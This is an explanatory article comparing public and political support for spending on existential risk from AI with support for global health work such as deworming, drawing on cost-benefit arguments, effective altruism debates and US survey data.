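# Public and Political Support for Prioritising Existential Risk from AI Alongside Global Health

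## The two causes and what it means to prioritise one

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's potential. Global health and development is work to improve the health and incomes of people in poor countries, for example through vaccines, malaria nets and deworming pills. Philanthropists call each a cause area, meaning a broad problem to which donors or governments can give money. Some people promote both causes, and some of them argue that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves at least as much money and political effort as the best health programmes. Most voters and politicians have never taken part in that debate. The evidence on whether they would agree is mostly American and mostly indirect, because few studies have asked people to weigh one cause against the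 other.

### Deworming as an example of global health work

Deworming pills act against two kinds of parasite. Soil-transmitted worms live in the gut and spread through faeces. Schistosomes, which cause schistosomiasis, enter through the skin when people wade or wash in infested water. Albendazole or mebendazole kills the gut worms, and praziquantel kills the schistosomes. Teachers or health workers usually give the drugs to every child in an affected area without testing anyone first. Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis and public policy*, put the cost of screening for gut worms at four to ten times the cost of treatment, and side effects are rare and mild. Deworming costs about $0.50 per person treated, according to GiveWell's *Combination Deworming* (2013, last updated 2025).

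GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its case for deworming has always been more about income than health. In 1998 a charity began a deworming programme for pupils at 75 schools in western Kenya. It could not afford to start everywhere at once, so it phased the schools in by group, assigning every third school on a list to the same group. This was close enough to random for economists to treat it as an experiment. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, tracked the pupils into their thirties. Pupils from the schools that started early had received two to three more years of treatment than those from the schools that started last, and as adults they spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour. The pills cost under a dollar per child per year, so the return was very large.

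Everyone in the dispute that followed accepts that the pills kill worms, but the evidence that they raise incomes comes mainly from this one experiment, in a district where more than 90% of children had worms at the outset. GiveWell calls the result suggestive and possibly unrepresentative, since most places that run deworming programmes today have much lighter infections. The short-term health gains one would expect to see before a lifelong gain in earnings are also small. Croke and colleagues pooled the trials of mass treatment and found that children gained an average of 0.14 kg. Welch, Ghogomu and colleagues (2019), in *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, used the records of individual children and found a gain of 0.05 kg, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded against treating whole populations. GiveWell kept funding deworming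 because it was cheap and the possible benefit was large. In August 2022 it took four deworming programmes off its list of top charities because, as Green (2022) reported in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, its new criteria required a high likelihood of significant impact. By 2025 it no longer counted deworming as a high-priority area and was winding down its support, partly because the programmes had worked (GiveWell, 2025). In Kenya, the share of people with gut worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% in 2021–22. GiveWell still funds treatment in parts of Nigeria, where its *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) rated the programme 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as handing out cash.

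Deworming is a fair stand-in for a cheap health programme with measurable results, but calling deworming "proven" and AI safety "speculative" overstates the contrast. The benefits of both are uncertain, but with deworming, researchers can run a trial and measure worm infections afterwards.

### Existential risk and the 2023 statement

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) applies the term to anything that could prematurely wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently destroy most of its potential. Besides extinction, this includes a civilisation that survives but stagnates permanently, one that reaches its full powers in an irreparably flawed form, and one that does well for a time and then ruins its prospects. Catastrophic risk is a looser term for the risk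 of very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity survives it.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows most clearly why the distinction should matter. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because the surviving 1% would be the ancestors of everyone who could ever live afterwards. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future. Cutting the risk of losing those lives by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a programme that saved a million people for certain.

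That sum assumes, as Bostrom notes, that lives have positive value, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it happens and whether or not the person already exists. If only people now alive count, the gap between Parfit's two wars shrinks to 1% of the world's population. Bostrom also accepts that no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities to most of the scenarios that matter, but argues that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

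AI is one of the technologies on Bostrom's list. The fear is that a system more capable than its makers could pursue goals they did not intend and could no longer correct, which is why researchers speak of "aligning" AI with human aims. This fear reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center argues that reducing the danger that AI will wipe out humanity should be "a global priority alongside" work on other threats to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress.

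Polls have since asked the public whether they agree with this sentence. It compares the risk from AI with other disasters, and it covers global health only so far as a pandemic is a health problem. The word "alongside" makes AI risk a priority without requiring anyone to drop another. Bill Gates, one of the world's best-known funders of global health, signed the statement. A person could consistently sign it and then give every spare dollar to deworming.

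### How one movement came to promote both

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, advocates for both causes. Oxford philosophers including Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it around the start of the 2010s. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), a hostile account of the movement, the philosopher Alice Crary writes that it began with poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals on factory farms, and that a conspicuous subset of members later turned to existential risk.

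Crary disapproves of that turn but explains well how it happened. Effective altruists assume that one can compare wellbeing from a detached, impartial standpoint. From that standpoint, a donor in London should think a child in Kenya matters as much as a child next door. The same reasoning applied across time implies that people who will live thousands of years from now matter as much too, and there could be so many of them that their interests can outweigh everything else. This view is called longtermism. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* quotes two versions from MacAskill. In the weaker one, improving the long-run future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and in "strong longtermism" it is *the* key priority.

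Not everyone in the movement agreed. Peter Singer, whose work on ethics originally inspired it, doubts that the present is a uniquely decisive moment. In the passage that Crary quotes, he argues that helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as anything to push things the right way if this is a turning point in history, and is worth doing even if it is not. Crary rejects both Singer's position and MacAskill's, arguing that the whole method fails to account for injustice. The dispute also became politically damaging in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, went bankrupt.

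A person can worry about AI without being a longtermist. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and concluded that anyone under about fifty might die of it. He also looked for a case where longtermists and people who count only the present generation would choose differently. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a war that kills all ten billion people alive, and suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth a hundred million lives. A donor who counts only the present generation is indifferent, while a longtermist chooses to remove the risk of war, because the war would also prevent future generations from being born. Alexander had to contrive the numbers to get this result and doubted that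 such choices come up in practice.

MacAskill, in a reply, was less sure that the two outlooks agree. Someone who cares only about people now alive might think the benefits of well-behaved AI outweigh the danger, and so want to speed the technology up. This difference seems real. A voter who fears dying in an AI disaster and a philosopher who fears for the next billion years may both sign the 2023 statement, but they could still disagree about how much delay, or how much forgone medicine, to accept to reduce the risk. There is also a cost-benefit case, counting only the present generation, for spending on catastrophic risk.

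### Worry, action, donations and priority

Much confusion about whether the public "supports" work on AI risk comes from treating four questions as one: whether the risk is worth worrying about, whether government should act on it, whether donors should fund work on it, and whether it should come before something else. A person could sensibly worry about AI, want strict rules for AI companies, decline to donate because no charity looks able to help, and refuse to move any money away from malaria nets. Only the last question is about priority in the strict sense, and pollsters ask it least often.

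Polls usually measure concern, which is how worried people say they are once the pollster has named the risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks when people must choose among issues or name one without prompting. Support is approval of a particular step, such as a law, a budget or a donation. High concern with low salience is common. Many people will say they worry about AI if asked, but the same people may mention prices when asked to name the country's biggest problem.

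In a poll from the week after the 2023 statement, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the American public, showed people the statement and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In the same poll, 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's negative effects on their daily lives. Part of that gap arises because one question was about extinction and the other about daily life. But agreeing with a statement also commits people to nothing, and Rethink Priorities warned that those who agreed might not support specific policies that would make AI risk as high a priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons. It added that people may also back a specific measure on AI without thinking the danger comparable to either.

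People can also think a problem is important without wanting charities to spend money on it. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a 2024 survey of 4,890 US adults, randomly assigned respondents to rate either the importance of various causes or their support for donations to them. The two ratings were closely related for most causes. The exception was nuclear weapons, where support for donations was much weaker than the importance rating would predict. The researchers guess that people see little a donation could do about nuclear war. If they are right, people might have the same doubt about AI risk, but much less doubt about deworming, where a pill costs fifty cents.

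### What different kinds of survey can show

A weighted poll estimates how a whole population would answer from a sample that differs somewhat from it. For its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and kept the 2,407 who answered properly and passed attention checks. It then modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicted an answer for each combination of those traits, and combined the predictions in proportion to the number of such people in the country. This refined form of weighting also yields estimates for subgroups, such as Republicans or the young. It cannot correct for badly worded questions or for traits that nobody measured. For example, the estimate will be off if people who join online panels are more relaxed about technology than others of the same age and education.

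Open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words, guard against a different problem, which is that some respondents say they have heard of things they haven't. In the 2024 survey, 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term that Rethink Priorities had invented. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but the figure dropped to 1 or 2% when the researchers asked for an explanation. An open question about the most important problem facing the country also picks up only what is already on people's minds, so it misses things they care about but don't think of at the time.

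In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Two ordinary polls with different wording may disagree because of the wording, the date or the people who took part. Random assignment within a single survey removes the last two explanations, so any difference not due to chance is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how the same matter is described. Researchers measure this effect minutes after people read the text, when no one has argued the other side. If every group rates only AI risk, even a large effect is little evidence about support for global health. To compare the two causes, people need to rate both on the same scale or, better, divide a fixed sum between them, since they can give both causes nine out of ten on a scale.

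## Arguments about what voters and governments will accept

Because there is so little direct evidence about priorities, advocates have mostly argued from what they think people want. The most detailed of these arguments uses a method from the economics of road safety.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Longtermism is an awkward basis for public policy because there is no obvious limit to the sacrifices it could justify. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give examples of what this could involve. The government might pay scientists high salaries to stay out of risky research, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.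 It would fund these measures by taxing consumption and cutting Social Security, medical care, parks and sport. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it.

They argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies it. American agencies use this kind of analysis for rules on transport and pollution, and executive orders have required it for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Officials estimate how much people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. If people will pay $700 each to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one death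 on average. Economists call this $7 million the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one at 17% or more over the next century, with AI the largest source, and at about 1.85% over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They suppose that a ten-year package of measures costing $400 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and value that reduction as follows:

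- The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happens. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- They assume that the government pays at the start of the decade and the benefit arrives at the end, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. This leaves $646 billion.
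- About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Most of these inputs are cautious, but the 0.1 points is a judgement that nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across a very large number of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. On their figures the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true effect were half what they assume. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With that guess, the department's main value for a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. With the cautious assumptions restored and a year of healthy life valued at $100,000, a yardstick from medicine, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the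 cost. American health researchers often use $50,000, which Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, and at that value the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth.

The results of such calculations can vary widely. In an older one, the American judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion by pricing each life at $50,000 and doubling the total as a crude allowance for future people. He used this figure to suggest that a particle collider experiment might not be worth running. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such experiments, criticises the analysis as fragile. Shulman and Thornley's lowest value for a life is 140 times Posner's, and they count only American lives, whereas he counted the whole world.

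The calculation is also of limited use for judging AI spending in particular. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which more than nine-tenths is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. To justify $10 billion on the same terms, the AI work would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, but they give no separate estimate of what it would achieve. The case for spending is also weaker for smaller or poorer countries. A country with a fifth of America's population, whose government valued a life at a fifth as much, would get a twenty-fifth of the benefit, or about $26 billion. Shulman and Thornley propose that several countries share the cost.

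A policy that passes a cost-benefit test can still lose votes. Shulman and Thornley expect their proposed policy to be acceptable because it asks citizens to pay little more than their own safety is worth to them. But the wages of roofers and miners reflect what people want in return for a familiar risk, and voters may treat an unfamiliar one quite differently. Shulman and Thornley concede that people find a global catastrophe hard to imagine, that politicians gain little by working to prevent one, and that calls for action are unlikely to be popular while most people know little about the danger. They think campaigners can change this. If they are right, surveys should find little spontaneous demand for action on AI risk, but broad support once someone proposes a measure that protects people now alive at a moderate price. Support should then fall as the price rises or as the benefits move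 into the far future.

### A comparison with deworming

Shulman and Thornley compare their package with other ways of saving American lives, such as transport and environmental regulation, but not with health programmes in poor countries, where saving a life costs far less.

Alexander reasons that extinction would kill about seven billion people, so lowering its probability by one in a million would save 7,000 lives on average. He estimates that charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save as many for $30 million, or about $4,300 per life. The same sum would pay for 60 million deworming treatments at $0.50 each. The main benefit of deworming is probably higher income, but if it does as much good per dollar as those charities, which is open to doubt, the treatments would be worth as much as saving 7,000 lives. The comparison then depends on whether spending $30 million on preventing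 catastrophe would lower the risk of extinction by more than one in a million.

| Assumed effect of the spending | Fall in risk for $30 million | Lives saved on average | Value compared with deworming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package lowers risk by 0.1 points for $400 billion | 1 in 13 million | 525 | About one-thirteenth |
| Whole package lowers risk by 0.5 points for $400 billion | 1 in 2.7 million | 2,625 | Just over a third |
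| Break-even | 1 in 1 million | 7,000 | Equal |
| AI work alone lowers risk by 0.1 points for $10 billion | 1 in 330,000 | 21,000 | Three times |

The table counts only people alive today, ignores discounting and assumes every dollar in a programme does the same amount of good. In a neglected field, the first $30 million may do much more than the last. Alexander thinks anyone with $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million, though he adds that nobody can reliably calculate such small numbers. Someone who gives no weight to future generations should prefer AI work to deworming if they share his optimism, but should prefer deworming if they use Shulman and Thornley's estimates for the whole package.

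The same package can be good value for the US government and poor value for a donor who cares equally about everyone alive, because the government will pay $7 million or more to save an American, while the donor can save a Kenyan for a few thousand dollars. $10 billion of AI work would have to lower the risk about twenty times as much to match deworming as to pass the American cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley make a good case for putting catastrophe prevention ahead of many domestic safety rules, but they offer much less guidance to a donor choosing between AI risk and the world's poorest people.

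Deworming can also enter the government's calculations through citizens' moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley want officials to count what citizens would pay to uphold these commitments, including those to people not yet born. If each American would give, say, $5 a year for this, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures that mainly help future generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. As grounds for optimism, they cite a survey in which the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% after a prompt to consider the long-term consequences. But Americans have moral commitments to foreigners too, and the same $1.65 billion would buy 3.3 billion deworming treatments. Only a survey can show whether Americans would rather pay for deworming or for protecting future generations.

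### Speaking of danger to people alive today

Alexander thinks longtermists and people who care only about the present generation will rarely disagree about what to do, so he sees nothing to gain from starting with the far future. He advises campaigners to say instead that AI might kill the listener and everyone the listener knows, which requires no unusual philosophy. He expects this to protect them from the charge of neglecting people who are suffering now, and to focus the argument on what he thinks matters most, whether the danger is real and near. He thinks philosophers who are actually motivated by longtermism should still say so.

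Claire Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, reached a similar view from leading a team at Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, that tried to bring more people into longtermist work. Her preferred message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a few people are being reckless with technology. She thought this would have been a weaker pitch ten years earlier, before AI had visibly improved, respected institutions had handled COVID-19 worse than many people expected, and events such as Russia's war on Ukraine had made sudden upheaval easier to believe in. She also noted that the motive needs little explaining, since many of the most popular stories are about saving the world.

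Zabel's strongest evidence against her own view was that few people working full-time on these risks had come to them through concern about the danger alone, and a surprisingly large number had come through effective altruism. Nick Laing, who commented on the post, predicted that plenty of people would agree with a warning about extinction but few would devote their lives to preventing it without a deeper philosophy. That may be true of recruits but matter much less for voters, because a campaign for a new law can succeed with millions of mildly worried supporters and doesn't need the commitment that a research institute needs from a few hundred people. Zabel was writing about recruits, so her experience is only indirect evidence about the electorate.

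MacAskill doubted that a message about danger would do better. In a long comment on Alexander's post, he argued that nobody can pick the best message without testing, because small changes of wording matter and audiences differ. For example, people who like "we care about future generations" may recoil from "we care about the unborn", which Americans associate with the abortion debate. He cited early message tests in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well and AI risk did poorly. The poor result for AI risk matters to Alexander's proposal because most people who work on existential risk think AI is the largest part of it, so a campaign about existential risk soon becomes a campaign about AI. MacAskill also had the impression that many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a preoccupation of the technology industry or a doomsday cult. He wrote the comment around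 the time his book came out in 2022, and opinion about AI may have changed a good deal since.

He also worried about persuading people of a conclusion without the reasons behind it. People told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse if the aim was to spare animals. Similarly, people who back AI safety only because they fear for their own lives might lose interest if progress in AI slowed.

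These claims are easy to test. If Alexander and Zabel are right, people who read about danger to themselves and their families should support action more than people who read about distant generations, and the gap should be widest among those who find longtermism strange. Alexander's warning that AI may kill anyone under about fifty also suggests that the message about personal danger should work better on younger people. If MacAskill is right, neither message will win everywhere, and which one does better will depend on the audience and the exact wording. None of these predictions concerns support for global health.

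### Critics who see neglect and concealment

Crary objects to longtermists' priorities as well as their message, so emphasising present danger may not answer the charge of neglecting the poor, as Alexander hoped it would. She argues that the preoccupation with extinction makes lesser disasters look minor, even when they kill enormous numbers of people. Her main example is climate change, which longtermists tend to rank below AI because some of humanity would probably survive it. The people it harms most are disproportionately poor and from racial minorities or Indigenous groups. She also cites a 2013 thesis by Nick Beckstead, a prominent longtermist, which argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying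 that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Even so, an opponent could easily use the original passage in an election.

She also objects on democratic grounds. Charitable foundations are largely exempt from tax, so when rich donors use them to promote AI safety, they spend money that the public could otherwise have taxed and allocated by vote, and hardly anyone can hold them to account. This objection is reasonable, but it applies just as much to a foundation that pays for malaria nets. It has less force against Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to do the spending, guided by what citizens are willing to pay.

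Some effective altruists answer the wider criticism by saying that their method allows them to support movements for social justice if those do the most good. Crary replies that such a detached method cannot recognise injustices that can only be explained by their history. She does not defend deworming charities either, and her earlier essay, *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, dismissed talk of doing the "most good" as confused. Someone persuaded by Crary would not move money from AI to deworming on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and might want political change instead of either.

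She makes a moral argument and does not forecast public opinion. But if many people share her objections, support for work on AI risk should drop when a survey compares it with helping people who are suffering now, or mentions the billionaires who fund it. Her hostility to existing economic institutions also suggests that resistance would be strongest on the left.

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman makes the more specific accusation that from the beginning the movement showed the public a campaign against poverty, while its leaders and most committed members cared mainly about AI and existential risk. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years observing the movement online without taking part, and drew on 4,836 of its public texts. Gleiberman argues that it was easy to lead people from one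 cause to the other because both were described in the same words. For newcomers, for example, "impartiality" meant caring about people regardless of where they live, while for insiders it mainly meant regardless of when they live. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, drew a "funnel", a term from marketing, with a large casual audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom.

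In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tend to start with global poverty or animal suffering and often come round to existential risk. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, said that the group put long-term causes first but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

Members of the movement reply that an honest answer to how to do the most good can change. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, has said openly that the public wrongly thinks the movement is only about giving to proven charities for the poor. A forum user whom Gleiberman quotes joined because of GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept longtermism, and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Other accounts of the movement's origins also give poverty a larger part. *Review of The Good It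 Promises, The Harm It Does* discusses a collection of critical essays that Crary co-edited. It traces the movement to GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that asks members to pledge part of their income, and says both focused on people now alive.

The documents show that several founders cared about existential risk early on, and that some organisers knew poverty was easier to win support for, but they are weaker evidence of deceit. MacAskill and others discussed existential risk on forums that anyone could read, and Gleiberman accepts that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. But testimony from contented members is biased, because people who felt misled are less likely to have stayed to write about it. Even Zabel, an insider, thought it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism first while expecting them to end up working on something more specific.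 Shulman and Thornley also recognise that the public might distrust longtermists, and argue that longtermists should keep to the limits of cost-benefit analysis and citizens' willingness to pay when they lobby in private as well as in public.

Gleiberman assumes that poverty relief attracts people and AI risk does not. If that is true, surveys should find that the general public ranks global health well above AI risk, that committed effective altruists rank them the other way round, and that people who like the movement's poverty work think less of the movement when they learn how much it spends on AI. The movement's own 2017 survey fits the first two predictions. It reported that newcomers typically favoured poverty relief and that AI became more appealing with time and exposure. This could be because members change their minds, because those who care most about poverty leave, or both.

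## Surveys that rate AI risk and global health together

Rethink Priorities' Pulse surveys come closest to testing Gleiberman's assumption that poverty relief attracts the public and AI risk does not. In them, American adults rate both causes and eight others on the same scale. The first wave, funded by Open Philanthropy, ran from July to September 2024 with 4,890 people, and the second ran from February to April 2025 with about 5,600. People in the first wave joined through online panels without knowing what the questions would cover, so the sample should not be skewed towards keen donors.

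### Ten causes on one scale

Each respondent rated all ten causes: cancer research, mental health, civil rights, nuclear weapons, global health and development, pandemic preparedness, existential risk, AI risk, climate change and farmed animal welfare. Respondents rated either the importance of each cause, on a scale up to 10, or their support for donations to it, on a scale from −3 to +3. Because everyone rated every cause, Rethink Priorities could compare each person's ratings of AI risk and global health.

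Cancer research came first in both waves of the Rethink Priorities survey. In the second, it had an average importance rating of 8.9, followed by mental health at 8.6 and civil rights and nuclear weapons, both at 8.3. Global health came fifth, ahead of pandemic preparedness, existential risk and AI risk. Climate change and farmed animal welfare tied for last at 7.4, so global health and AI risk were less than a point apart. Gleiberman was right about the order, but most Americans also seem to think AI risk matters.

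AI risk did worse when the question was about donations. Average support was 2.4 for cancer research, 2.2 for mental health and 1.1 for AI risk, which tied with nuclear weapons for last. In the first wave, farmed animal welfare, which respondents thought the least important of the ten causes, drew slightly more support for donations than AI risk. An average of 1.1 still means mild approval, so few people can have objected strongly to others donating to the cause.

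An older survey produced a similar ranking. In results published in 2019 by GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance, Americans rated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. *Appendix C* lists harmful consequences of AI with an average likelihood of 45%, the joint lowest, and an impact score of 2.29. The spread of infectious diseases scored 50% and 2.69, and food crises 52% and 2.76.

Rethink Priorities also estimated the chance that a randomly chosen adult would rate one cause above another, which it calls the probability of superiority, because averages do not show how many people prefer each cause. A value of 0.5 means that adults are equally likely to rate either cause higher, and a value of 1 means that everyone would rate the first one higher. In the first wave, the value for donations to cancer research against donations to global health was 0.69, so about 69 out of 100 adults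 would support cancer research more strongly and 31 would favour global health.

That reading is slightly too simple, because many people give two causes the same score, and the measure usually splits these ties equally. Suppose 54 of the 100 adults preferred cancer research, 16 preferred global health and 30 scored them the same. Cancer research would be credited with 15 of the ties, and the result would again be 0.69. A clear lead on this measure can therefore include many people with no preference.

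The comparison also confounds the kind of problem with where the people affected live. When a reader asked why mental health scored so far above global health, Jamie Elsey, who analysed the data, replied that worries about mental health at home probably explained quite a bit of the gap. The survey's description of mental health mentioned access to care in the United States. Cancer and AI also threaten Americans, while global health mainly helps people abroad. Global health still scored higher than AI risk despite this disadvantage.

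### Where the parties differ

Democrats gave most causes higher ratings than Republicans did, with Independents in between. Climate change divided them most, with Democrats rating its importance at 8.7 and Republicans at 5.8 in the first wave. Cancer research scored between 8.9 and 9.0 in all three groups. Global health showed a moderate gap between the parties, while the gap for AI risk was more like that for cancer research. The pattern was much the same in the second wave, and Jacomassi's *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* again listed AI risk among the causes with fairly consistent support across parties. Rethink Priorities did not single out existential risk as either divisive or neutral.

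If Republicans and Democrats rate AI risk about equally but Republicans rate global health lower, global health's lead over AI risk must be smaller among Republicans. That lead may have shrunk further between the waves. Republicans' average rating of the importance of global health fell by 0.25 points and Independents' by 0.11, soon after the Trump administration cut foreign aid. The change across the whole population was too small to distinguish from chance. Rethink Priorities planned to check in a third wave whether the decline continued, but had published no results from one by early December 2026.

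Supporting global health means helping foreigners, which the parties disagreed about long before Pulse. By 2024, party leaders had said much less to voters about what to think of AI risk. This could explain why the party gap was smaller on AI risk, although the surveys did not ask people for their reasons. Rethink Priorities sees that small gap as an opening for bipartisan safety regulation. It may well be, but opinion could split if party leaders took opposite positions, and voters in both parties could find a cause equally acceptable without considering it a priority.

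### Effective altruism and the 10% pledge

The philosophical debate over longtermism has reached few Americans. About 5% claimed to have heard the word, fewer than claimed to know a term that Rethink Priorities had made up. In the second wave, Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% had heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, but 20% had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, who had publicly promoted effective altruism.

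To learn how everyone else might react, Rethink Priorities gave a short description to people who did not know the movement. It covered the movement's aims and named global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI as its main causes. In the second wave, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. Democrats liked it more than Republicans did, and the gap widened between the waves:

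| Positive reaction to the description | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% |

Independents were close to Republicans in 2024, at 61%. Even in 2025, only 10% of Republicans reacted negatively, so most Republicans who didn't react positively had no strong view of the idea.

These reactions don't fit the expectation, suggested by Crary's criticism, that resistance would be strongest on the left. They do less to settle Gleiberman's charge that the movement attracts people with its work on poverty and then leads them to AI. Most respondents approved of a description that mentioned both, but they all read the same text, so the survey couldn't show whether mentioning AI put people off. Rethink Priorities could have tested this by leaving AI out of the description for half of them.

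Among the few people who actually knew the movement, 65–70% viewed it positively in 2025 and 20–28% viewed it negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX viewed the movement less favourably. The scandal may have caused this, but people who follow the news closely enough to know about FTX may differ in other ways too.

Approval of helping the poor also has limits. In the first wave, half the sample read an argument that most Americans are rich by world standards and so could, and morally should, give 10% of their income to charities helping people in low-income countries. More people disagreed than agreed at every income level, and overall more than three times as many disagreed strongly as agreed strongly. Democrats, Black respondents and people aged 18 to 24 were about evenly split. Rethink Priorities points out that the wording was more forceful than in real giving pledges, which invite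 individuals to give without judging most of the country.

Some of the resistance may come from people underestimating how rich they are by global standards. When the other half of the sample estimated how their household compared with the rest of the world, those with pre-tax incomes between $50,000 and $79,999 thought on average that they were richer than 43% of households. According to a calculator from Giving What We Can, a family of two adults and two children living on $50,000 after tax is richer than about 83%. Rethink Priorities doubts that correcting the error would change many minds, because people compare themselves with their neighbours and have bills to pay.

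The pledge would have required a personal sacrifice, while the ratings only measured whether respondents thought a cause mattered or that other people should donate to it. Rethink Priorities did not ask for a similar sacrifice to reduce AI risk, so the strong resistance to the pledge does not show whether people would rather pay for global health or for reducing AI risk.

### How likely extinction would have to be

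A cause can rate eight out of ten and still rank below several others. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China that examined what would lead people to put preventing extinction first. The studies asked about extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics.

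In an online survey in July 2022, Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next hundred years. The median answer was 5%, the same as in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30%. Among 143 people in China, the median answers to the two questions were 15% and 40%, but with samples this small, the differences between the countries could be due to chance.

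In the American sample, 71% gave a higher figure for the second question than for the first, which means they thought extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority. Yet 63% of the same sample agreed that reducing the risk "should be the very highest priority". At least a third of the sample must therefore have agreed with the statement while giving figures that contradicted it. It is easy to agree with such a statement when no other issue is mentioned, and polls that ask only about AI risk have the same weakness.

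In March 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by their importance for society, from 1 (most important) to 8 (least important). Ranking makes it harder for respondents to call every issue important out of politeness.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
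| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

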